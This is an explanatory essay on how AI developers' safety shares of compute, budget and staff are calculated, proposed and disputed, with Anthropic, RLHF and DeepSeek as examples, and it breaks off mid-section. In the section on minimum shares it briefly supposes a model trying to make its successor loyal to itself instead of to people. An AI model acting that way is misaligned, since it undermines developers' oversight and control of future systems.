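# Why share-of-budget and share-of-compute figures for AI safety mislead

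## What a safety share measures

A safety share is the effort an AI developer puts into making its systems safe, as a percentage of some larger total. Developers publish safety shares as evidence that they take the risks of their products seriously, critics compile their own, and some researchers have proposed a minimum share for the whole industry. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one of the few such figures to come from inside a leading laboratory. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

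Compute is the work that AI chips do, usually counted in chip-hours. In company accounts, the word also covers data centres and power, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. Anthropic published the 6% figure alongside measurements of how much of its research AI now does and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic says it tracks compute in particular because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

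Any figure of this kind is a fraction,

s = N / D,

where N is what somebody counts as safety effort and D is the total effort, both in one unit and over one period. For Anthropic's figure, N is the compute that went to safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, D is all the compute that went to AI research and development (R&D) in that week, and s is about 0.06. The percentage means little once it loses its N and its D, and it loses them easily. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward safety monitoring, which widens the total and narrows the safety work. The 12% is a companion figure. Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give it as the safety share of the research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute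 in July* (2026) gives it as the share of R&D compute that AI-driven research uses, which would make it no safety share at all. Most of the coverage supports the safety reading.

### How a developer uses its chips and staff

A developer starts building a large language model with a long training run, adjusting the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how the model behaves. Researchers also run experiments on algorithms and data alongside both stages, and most of these experiments never become products. Running the model is called inference, whether the model is answering customers' requests or the company is using it to write code, take tests or produce practice attempts for further training.

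*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute, and gives an invented company as an example. The company uses 64% of its compute on R&D that makes models more capable and 4% on other R&D. Serving customers takes 19%, plus another 2% for customer traffic that is later used in training. Safeguard classifiers take 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle capacity from spare chips, downtime and new racks that are not yet running.

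Real accounts are coarser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers, and the site estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. All of the company's workloads share one pool of compute, and it does not disclose how it decides the split.

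Developers whose accounts show both figures spend less on staff than on compute. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half, according to figures that Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the industry, took from the two Chinese developers' listing documents. A frontier developer's staff includes researchers who try to make models more capable, researchers who study how models fail, engineers who keep the chips in use, and the sales, legal and policy teams found at any large company.

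Arguments about what belongs in N often involve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and refusal training. In RLHF, workers judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* calls it a very common method in language models. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, for instance by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. Both techniques are part of post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that post-training can also improve a model's reasoning, so safety and capability work happen at the same stage of development and sometimes in the same training run.

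A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks what users send in, or what the main model sends back, for signs of misuse. It runs for as long as the product does, and its cost grows with the number of customers. Developers also monitor their own agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect.

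### Five choices behind the percentage

A safety share depends on what counts as safety, what counts as the total, which unit and period it uses, and who does the counting. Each choice can change the share substantially even when the developer's conduct stays the same.

The numerator of a safety share depends on what counts as safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes Anthropic's safety work as including alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing its behaviour and abilities). Where compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, which is why it calls the 6% figure conservative. Dean and Larsen define safety more narrowly. They count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect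 on capability, even if it also helps safety, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give.

The safety share depends heavily on how work that helps both safety and capability is classified. Suppose that of 100 units of R&D compute, 3 go to work that only helps safety, 5 to work that helps safety more than capability, 4 to work that helps both equally, and 88 to everything else. Dean and Larsen's rule counts 3% as safety. A rule that also counts work that helps safety more than capability gives 8%, and one that counts everything with a safety benefit gives 12%.

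The total can also be defined in several ways, such as a developer's R&D compute, all the compute it uses, or its whole budget. If all the "other R&D" at Dean and Larsen's invented company were safety work, safety would get 4% of total compute and 5.9% of R&D compute. The company's safeguard classifiers fall outside R&D, so a share of R&D compute would leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator. Even "all compute" needs a definition, because some developers mainly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute each developer uses rather than what it owns.

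A safety share can be measured in compute, money, staff or published papers. A small team that reads transcripts of a model's conversations may need many hours of skilled attention but hardly any chips, so its work barely shows up in a share of compute. According to Business Today, Anthropic gives this caveat about its own figure, saying that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Compute is also hard to add up, because Anthropic uses four kinds of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and an hour on one kind is not equivalent to an hour on another. Dean and Larsen would convert them all into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Converting to dollars distorts the share in a different way, because Anthropic pays more per unit for short-term compute than for capacity it booked long before.

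The period matters because the mix of work changes. In a week when a large training run fills the chips, safety's share will probably be low, and it will rise when the run ends even if the safety teams do nothing new. A figure for a single week in July cannot show whether such a run was under way. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would at least let readers see the swings. Over longer periods, growth in the total matters most. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about 3.8 times the bill for the first half of 2025. If its spending on safety compute had stayed level in dollars, safety's share of the bill would have fallen by almost three quarters.

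Finally, the person counting may work inside or outside the company. An insider can see which project each chip served, but has a stake in the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor metrics such as these. Outsiders without that access rely on indirect evidence. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at four laboratories after the laboratories declined to supply numbers.

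Estimates of the total can be wrong too. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, and warned that its Anthropic estimates were somewhat speculative. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* later reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion, citing the company's prospectus. Some of the gap may come from accounting, because the earlier estimate started from a loss before depreciation. Still, dividing a safety budget by the lower figure would have overstated the share by about 30%.

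The table lists the figures that come up most often. OpenAI's 20% was a pledge and the one third was a proposal from a group of AI researchers, so neither is a measurement.

| Figure | Unit | Denominator | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Compute | Anthropic's AI R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic, in Infobae |
| About 12% | Compute | Anthropic's compute for AI-driven R&D | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic, in Mint |
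| About 3.4% (373 people) | Staff | Over 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | One-off count | Glass.ai, in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* |
| 20% | Compute | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Pledge of 2023, over four years | OpenAI |
| At least one third | Money | AI R&D budgets | Proposal of 2023 | Group of AI researchers |

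### Care, safety and cost

People use these percentages to judge how much a developer cares about safety, how much safety it gets for its effort, and how many resources it would need to align its systems properly. These are separate matters, and a developer could do well on one and badly on another.

When most critics ask whether a developer cares about safety, they want to know what it is willing to give up. A safety share shows where resources went, but not what the developer gave up to put them there. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety compute can come from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from capability research, which delays them. These are very different sacrifices for a company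 in a race, but they produce nearly the same safety share. If a developer has 100 units of R&D compute with 6 on safety and adds 4 more to safety, the safety share of R&D compute rises to 9.6% when the units come from customers and 10% when they come from capability research.

N and D are both inputs, such as chips or salaries. Inputs may yield outputs, such as a research finding or a working classifier, and those outputs may or may not lower the risk of harm, which is the outcome people want. Two developers can each report 6% even if one has found a serious flaw in its model and the other has spent the week on tests that every model passes.

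The cost of alignment has a name of its own. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. When all of it takes the form of money, it is easy to write down. If an unaligned system costs U and an equally able aligned one costs A, the tax is

T = (A − U) / U.

Suppose the unaligned system costs $100 million and the aligned one costs $130 million, so the tax is 30%. A developer that pays the full tax and has no other safety spending will report a safety share of 30/130, or about 23%, because the total includes the extra $30 million. In general, a fully paid tax of T appears as a share of T / (1 + T), so a share of one third would correspond to a tax of 50%.

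The conversion only works for a developer that has paid the full tax. A developer facing the same 30% tax could spend 6%, release a system that is not aligned, and truthfully report the 6%. The formula also doesn't cover a tax that takes the form of delay or weaker performance. If the aligned system costs no more but arrives six months later, T is zero in money, but the developer gives up six months' lead over its competitors.

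## The case for judging developers by a safety share

Most people who want developers to publish a safety share, or to meet a minimum one, accept that a company could report a high figure and still release a dangerous system. They argue that outsiders have little else to judge by. A developer can express concern about safety without acting on it, and the worst harms from AI have not happened yet, so there is no record of them to consult. An auditor can already measure how much a developer spends on safety.

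### Why a share

The argument from sacrifice depends on compute being scarce. Anthropic's workloads share one pool of compute, and Gan reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, demand has historically exceeded capacity. When Anthropic uses an hour of chip time for safety research, it therefore gives up the chance to sell that hour to a customer or use it on its next model. A one-week sample cannot establish that the 6% safety share held throughout the first half of 2026. If it did, safety work would have taken a little over $350 million of the roughly $5.9 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use. Spending that much would suggest that the company takes safety seriously, since it could surely get good publicity for less.

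How much a developer gives up by using chips for safety depends on what it could have earned by using them for something else. If customers insist on a misuse filter, the chips that run it are already making money, and a developer that counts them as safety has sacrificed little. The case for judging developers by a safety share is strongest for research that no customer would pay for.

Tracking one company's safety share over time requires a less exact definition of safety work. Suppose a company counts generously and reports double the share that a strict auditor would find. As long as it keeps to the same rule, a fall from 12% to 6% corresponds to a fall from 6% to 3% on the strict count, and outsiders can see that safety's share is shrinking without agreeing on exactly what counts as safety. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*,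 wants companies to report regularly how they use compute for a related reason. Once third-party auditors check the reports, a company can credibly show what percentage of its compute goes to AI R&D, and others can respond.

A safety share can also be measured before anything goes wrong. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from crashes, but *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that judging by results fails "when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". Tests of a model's abilities and expert estimates of risk are available before the harm too. But a share has an advantage over expert estimates, because two auditors with the same logs and the same rule should arrive at roughly the same number.

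The most important argument for policy is about competition. A developer that unilaterally moves chips from capability research to safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. A common minimum removes much of that penalty, and a percentage does so more evenly than a fixed amount. If a company with 100 units of R&D compute and a rival with 80 each give 25% to safety, they keep 75 and 60 units for everything else, and the leader's advantage stays at 5 to 4. If each must give 20 units instead, they keep 80 and 60, and the advantage widens to 4 to 3.

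Some developers may match a competitor's safety share even if no rule requires it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the story and worries that some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also considers the standard that Anthropic sets for others "woefully inadequate". Amodei was talking about practices in general. A published safety share might spread in the same way, but recruits could only compare companies that calculate it the same way.

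### One third of R&D budgets

The best-known demand for a minimum safety share came from a group that included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Their paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024) asks large technology firms and public funding bodies to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a set of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

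The case for more safety spending is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that very capable general-purpose systems will be safe, and more research may bring progress. Without that progress, developers must risk either building unsafe systems or "falling behind competitors who are willing to take more risks". The one-third demand covers a wide range of work, including methods for assessing whether a model is inclined to use dangerous abilities, and tools to detect AI-enabled influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks. A company could therefore meet part of its third by defending the public against other companies' models. That may be money well spent, but it is weak evidence that the company's own models are safe.

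*Managing extreme AI risks* justifies its demand for one third of the budget by describing that share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". This is literally true only if about another third goes to neither purpose. If safety and capability research divide the whole budget, capability research gets twice as much. The number is best read as a demand for safety to become one of an AI company's main research areas, when the group thought it was far from that.

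### Minimum shares and caps

The AI Futures Project instead aims to slow the arrival of more capable systems, an approach it calls pacing. In August 2026 it proposed that the US government require developers to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In its worked example, the rule applies once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone the project calls Automated Coder.

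The minimum for serving customers keeps revenue coming in while the company does less capability research. The safety minimum puts some of the freed chips to work on the risks themselves, since some safety research and close monitoring of models in use need a lot of compute. The percentages are examples, not calculated values. The safety minimum is far more demanding than it looks beside the one-third proposal. Safety would get 25% of all compute and capability research only 5%, so safety would make up five sixths of the compute for the two combined.

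The AI Futures Project expects companies to try to pass off capability research as safety research, and doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. It therefore proposes that compute count towards the minimum only if the company publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code, or if it donates the compute to outside safety non-profits. A company that did capability research under this rule would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every rival.

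Publication can make the research less relevant to the models that matter, because researchers may keep a company's latest methods out of their experiments to avoid leaking them. The project would therefore set the minimum at about 5% at first, low enough to do no great harm even if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it once the rules seemed to work. Even its own projection assumes that the 25% would help capability research as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the 5% that the rule officially permits.

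Dean and Larsen, whose proposal the same group published in November, would cap capability research instead. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Most of the expected benefit comes from this slower pace. A cap lets the company decide where the freed compute goes, and in their invented example most of it goes to serving customers rather than to safety research. Capability R&D falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safeguard classifiers and R&D with little effect on capability each rise from 4% to 11%.

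A fixed percentage also appeals to regulators because they can set it without knowing which safety research will work. In Gan's model, committing early to a constant share has little downside, provided that safety work does not also advance capability.

### A percentage from nuclear power

None of these proposals derives its percentage from experience in another dangerous industry, but ptd (2026) tries to do so in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. In this November post on the forum LessWrong, ptd asks developers to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests of ability. The share would then rise as models improved.

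The argument takes the percentage from nuclear power and the trigger from a comparison of disasters.

1. Nuclear plants often put 20 to 30% of their capital costs into safety, at the lower bound, according to ptd, who takes the midpoint of 25%.
2. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl, did about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far, on ptd's reading, was the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion.
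3. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI score of 169.
4. A rise of 5 ECI points used to go with a doubling in the length of task that a model can complete, as the testing organisation METR measures it. For simplicity, ptd treats it as a doubling of danger as well.

The trigger of 205 follows from steps 2 to 4. Chernobyl did between 117 and 233 times as much damage as the hack, or roughly seven to eight doublings. At 5 points per doubling, this adds 34 to 39 points to Astra's score, putting the trigger between 203 and 208.

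The result depends mostly on step 4, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. Task length measures how much work a model can finish, but damage also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. The trigger is also sensitive to how fast danger is assumed to grow with the score. If danger doubled every 2.5 points, the trigger would be between 186 and 189. If it doubled every 10 points, the trigger would be between 238 and 248. A safety commitment that started there would come too late to be much use, because in the AI Futures Project's model, AI already outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task at a score of about 210.

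Step 3 is also loose. Astra was the strongest public model at the time of the hack, but that does not show the attackers needed a model that strong. If a weaker one would have been enough, the starting point is too high. Step 2 compares the worst accident in about seventy years of nuclear power with the worst attack in a few years of capable AI, so the AI figure may change quickly.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, 31 points short of the trigger. Under ptd's assumption, danger would double about six more times before the commitment took effect.

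Another problem is that nobody seems to have chosen the 25% as a target. In two accounts of nuclear costs, the spending followed from safety requirements. According to the Cato Institute's *would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy*, US safety regulation grew during the 1970s and 1980s, and plants needed more materials and labour to comply. In the worst cases, builders had to rework half-finished plants to meet new standards, which caused large delays and cost overruns. Some of the rules came from experience, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned through a room full of cables. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* describes how operators of early reactors added safety equipment as the fleet ran into trouble, which raised capital costs.

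A safety share that results from meeting a standard can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion, including $2.5 billion for safety. If an engineer finds a way to meet the same standard for $1 billion less, the safety share drops from 25% to about 17%, although the plant is just as safe. If poor management instead adds $1 billion of rework to the safety systems, the share rises to about 32%, but the plant is no safer. The Cato Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, says nobody knows whether the tighter nuclear rules were worth their cost.

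The units do not match either. Capital cost is what an owner pays to build a plant, and much of it goes to physical protection that engineers know how to design, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The 25% for AI would be a share of running compute, and much of it would go to research on unsolved problems, since developers cannot yet buy an equivalent of a containment building.

A safety share can still serve as a rough benchmark. If ptd's figures are right, an industry that had to meet strict safety standards ended up spending about a quarter of its construction costs on them. An AI company that spends a few per cent may have found a cheaper route to safety, but it more likely hasn't met a comparable standard. The comparison justifies suspicion of such a company, but it gives little reason to choose 25% over 15% or 40% as the threshold.

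### How much would be worth spending

Economists usually start from the size of the danger and ask what it is worth paying to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product through reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at least that high, so Jones argues that a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

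His short calculation uses the value that US policymakers place on preventing a death, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or around 5% of GDP. With the effectiveness of the spending written in, the largest annual share of GDP worth paying is

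share = (e × r × v) / (t × y),

where r is the risk, v the value of preventing a death, t the number of years, y GDP per person and e the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. The 5% assumes that e is 1, so that the money removes the whole risk. If it removes half, the most worth paying is 2.5% of GDP, and if it removes a fifth, 1%. Jones attaches the condition himself: 5% a year could be justified "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

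The formula gives the most that a society should pay for a given reduction in risk, but the best amount also depends on how quickly the returns fall. In an invented example, spending a fixed sum per person halves the risk, spending the same sum again halves what remains, and so on. Starting from a 1% risk, the first halving is worth $50,000 per person, the second $25,000, the third $12,500, the fourth $6,250 and the fifth $3,125. Society should keep buying halvings as long as each is worth more than it costs. The last column of the table is based on a GDP per person of $100,000.

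| Cost of each halving, per person | Halvings worth buying | Total per person | Share of GDP a year, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 4 | $20,000 | 1% |
| $20,000 | 2 | $40,000 | 2% |
| $60,000 | 0 | $0 | 0% |

The best share is low when safety work is very cheap, highest when the cost is moderate, and zero when the work costs more than it is worth. So even someone certain of the size of the risk cannot name the right share without knowing what safety work achieves.

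Jones's full model shows the same sensitivity. Klement summarises some of the results in *preventing the terminator scenario*. The best amount to spend falls to 5.9% of GDP a year if spending removes only 20% of the risk instead of half, and is 8.3% if the risk over the next ten years is half as large as in the main case. Valuing future generations raises it to 29.5%. In most of his scenarios, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations count for nothing. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

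Jones's model supports spending much more on reducing AI risk, but it doesn't show what share a developer should spend on safety, because it measures spending as a share of GDP. One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, more than 15 times Anthropic's entire compute bill at the rate of early 2026. A company could put all of its compute into safety and still account for only a small part of Jones's total, and governments might do most of the spending. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research, which would raise the money without setting any company's share.

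### A floor or a signal

Supporters of these shares make modest claims for them. ptd writes that 25% is obviously not enough just before AI outperforms top experts, but defends it as something companies might accept and as a precedent for stricter rules. Dean and Larsen think the year gained by their cap is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* leaves open whether technical work can solve the problems in time, however much companies spend.

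The AI Futures Project goes furthest, describing its own shares as "imperfect proxies" for lower risk. It argues that a constant share gains most of its extra time early, while models are still relatively weak, but that extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. It would prefer a limit on risk, such as a rule that each company may run no more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors. Aviation already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight-hour, and manufacturers may spend whatever share of their budgets it takes to comply.

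Compute shares remain on the project's list because risk ceilings also have weaknesses. Assessors must estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, companies will press them for low estimates, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it dislikes. A minimum compute share applies equally to every company, and breaches are easier to prove.

In the project's own example, a company catches one of its models trying to make the next model loyal to the current one instead of to people. The model should be withdrawn until the company has good safeguards, but the company could leave it running and still meet a 25% minimum.

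## Whether safety work can be separated from commercial work

Critics think the published figures for safety's share of budget or compute are too high, because companies count work they would do for profit anyway, while developers think outsiders' estimates are too low, because the people who make a model safer work all over the company. Both objections start from the premise that a single piece of work often makes a model both safer and easier to sell. An accountant therefore cannot tell from the work alone which work to count as safety.

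### Overcounting and undercounting

A bank will not give its customers a chatbot that insults them or invents the terms of their loans. Any company that wants to sell to banks therefore has to train its model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and test it before launch, whatever its managers think about catastrophic risk. Critics see this as an ordinary part of making a product that people will buy. They argue that a developer gives up little by doing it, even if the work is useful.

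The objection is weaker when critics exclude all spending on refusals and testing, because safety spending is profitable only up to a point. Suppose a misuse filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests is enough to protect a company's reputation, but the company pays for one that stops 99%. The extra cost is a commercial sacrifice, but it falls under the same budget line as the spending that pays for itself, and often goes toward the same piece of software.

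Developers made the opposite complaint in March 2026, after the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published Glass.ai's count of safety staff. Anthropic replied that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", according to her column in Mint. Anthropic also said the estimate of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind said people across the company contributed to safety, and OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing.

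People can do safety work without having "safety" in their job titles. Someone who chooses the documents for a model's first training run can leave out instructions for making weapons, and someone on the infrastructure team can make the model harder for thieves to copy. If a company moved all such tasks to a separate department, the share of its staff counted as working on safety would rise, but its models might become less safe because the safety staff would hear about design decisions too late to change them.

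Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines, is meant to shape everything Claude does. One person was its main author, which Olson takes in her column as a sign of how little the company invests in such work. But that author adds one person to a headcount whether the guidelines work well or badly.

Outsiders can't check the developers' reply. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. A company could truthfully say that safety is everyone's job whether every engineer thinks about it or nobody in particular is responsible for it.

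Safety work can still be counted when it is spread across teams. Anthropic sorted a week of its R&D compute into safety and capability work, with a rule for work that could count as either. Compute is easier to sort than staff time, because a job on a cluster has an owner, code and data attached to it, while there is usually no such record of how an engineer spends an afternoon. Still, a company that can classify its compute could ask its staff to estimate how they divide their time.

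If product engineers do some safety work, safety researchers probably also do some product work, such as fixing a behaviour that annoys customers. A full count of safety work would add the engineers' safety hours and subtract the researchers' product hours. The developers who replied to Olson mentioned the engineers' safety work but not the researchers' product work.

### What RLHF bought in 2022

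RLHF is the best test of these objections because it came out of alignment research and then became a standard part of making a chatbot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which predicted text, into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF.

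All this took little compute compared with training GPT-3, which had required 3,640 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day.) For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, together just under 1.8% of the compute used to train GPT-3. These figures exclude experiments and the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues put the whole cost at a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

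The contractors then compared the models' answers, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They recommend spending more on alignment partly because it was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had in mind.

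A company with no interest in safety would still have wanted that result. Safety improved less consistently. On tasks that required working only from text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but more toxic answers when the prompt told it to be as biased as possible. It did not do significantly better on either of two tests of bias. At this stage OpenAI let the model comply with harmful requests and left refusals for later work. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

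A developer that counts all of this training in N is therefore including work that made the model more truthful, but also more useful to customers and to people with bad intentions. The same 65 petaflop/s-days produced all three effects.

### Whether RLHF research was safety research

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT had made language models famous, he defended that research in a post titled *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

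Christiano's argument starts from his view of a workable alignment method, in which people, perhaps with help from AI systems, judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and then train the model to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this method to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do serious harm. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later.

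In his view, getting RLHF to work changed that. Researchers could study its failures in real systems instead of guessing at them. It also gave them components for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. He thinks it is hard to make progress on the difficult alignment problems without implementing the basic solutions first.

The main criticism of the research was that it made AI more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano thought the effect was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies had more and more reason to adopt RLHF whether or not safety researchers developed it. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020,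 and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

One critic, replying under the post, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. The critic considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic also doubted that other companies were about to do the same thing, because the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

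Christiano replied that RLHF was only a modest improvement over supervised fine-tuning. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. In his view, OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model on good dialogues without RLHF, and the public would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

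Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised baseline's about 73% of the time, so RLHF made a noticeable difference. But that is weak evidence about how many people would have signed up for a ChatGPT without RLHF. On that question, Christiano's account seems more plausible than the critic's, since the free, simple chat window was also new. The critic's $10 billion is also an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole, and the share due to RLHF is a separate guess.

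In his defence of RLHF, Christiano plays down the harm by saying that companies would have adopted the method anyway. Critics of safety shares give the same reason for leaving RLHF out. If he is right, a company deserves less credit for using RLHF today. He also writes that work on RLHF is not automatically alignment work, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. By that standard, research on RLHF in 2017 could belong in N even if its routine use in 2026 does not.

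### Post-training since then

Post-training is now a much larger item than it was at the time of InstructGPT, and most of the growth has little to do with safety. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives unusually clear figures. Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3, or about 0.2%. At the company's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $10,000, excluding earlier research and experiments. The report says DeepSeek post-trained the model "to align it with human preferences and further unlock its potential", a purpose that combines safety and capability.

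A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, the long first run on text. That is over fifty times the proportion a year earlier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the phone maker Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning alone for the larger of its two new models, and illustrates the benefit with scores on a software engineering test. The essay *evidence that recent ai gains are mostly from inference* explains that companies found this kind of training attractive because it started from such a small base that they could increase it by a factor of 10 or 100 before doubling the total compute for a model.

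Much of the new training teaches models to reason through mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek merged its training for reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment into one stage, because models trained in several stages tend to lose earlier skills. A program scores answers in reasoning and agent tasks, and a separate model grades answers to general requests against a list of criteria for each prompt.

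DeepSeek's total training compute is almost useless for working out how much went to alignment. The company could count how many prompts were about alignment, but a long mathematical proof uses far more compute than a polite refusal. It could measure the compute used on each kind of prompt, but all the prompts change the same model, and training on one kind may improve or damage its behaviour on another. DeepSeek would have to choose a convention for dividing the compute, and another company could reasonably choose a different one.

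The old habit of treating post-training as the alignment stage would now give absurd results. If a developer with DeepSeek's figures counted all post-training as safety work, its safety share of training compute would have risen from 0.2% to about 9% in a year, even if it had done no additional safety work.

### Four rules for counting

A laboratory's safety share depends heavily on which work is counted as safety. For example, a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 units of effort in a year spends 60 on RLHF to make its model more helpful, 40 on refusal training and safeguard classifiers, 20 on testing before launch, and 10 on research into how to align much more capable future systems. The other 870 go to work that nobody would call safety.

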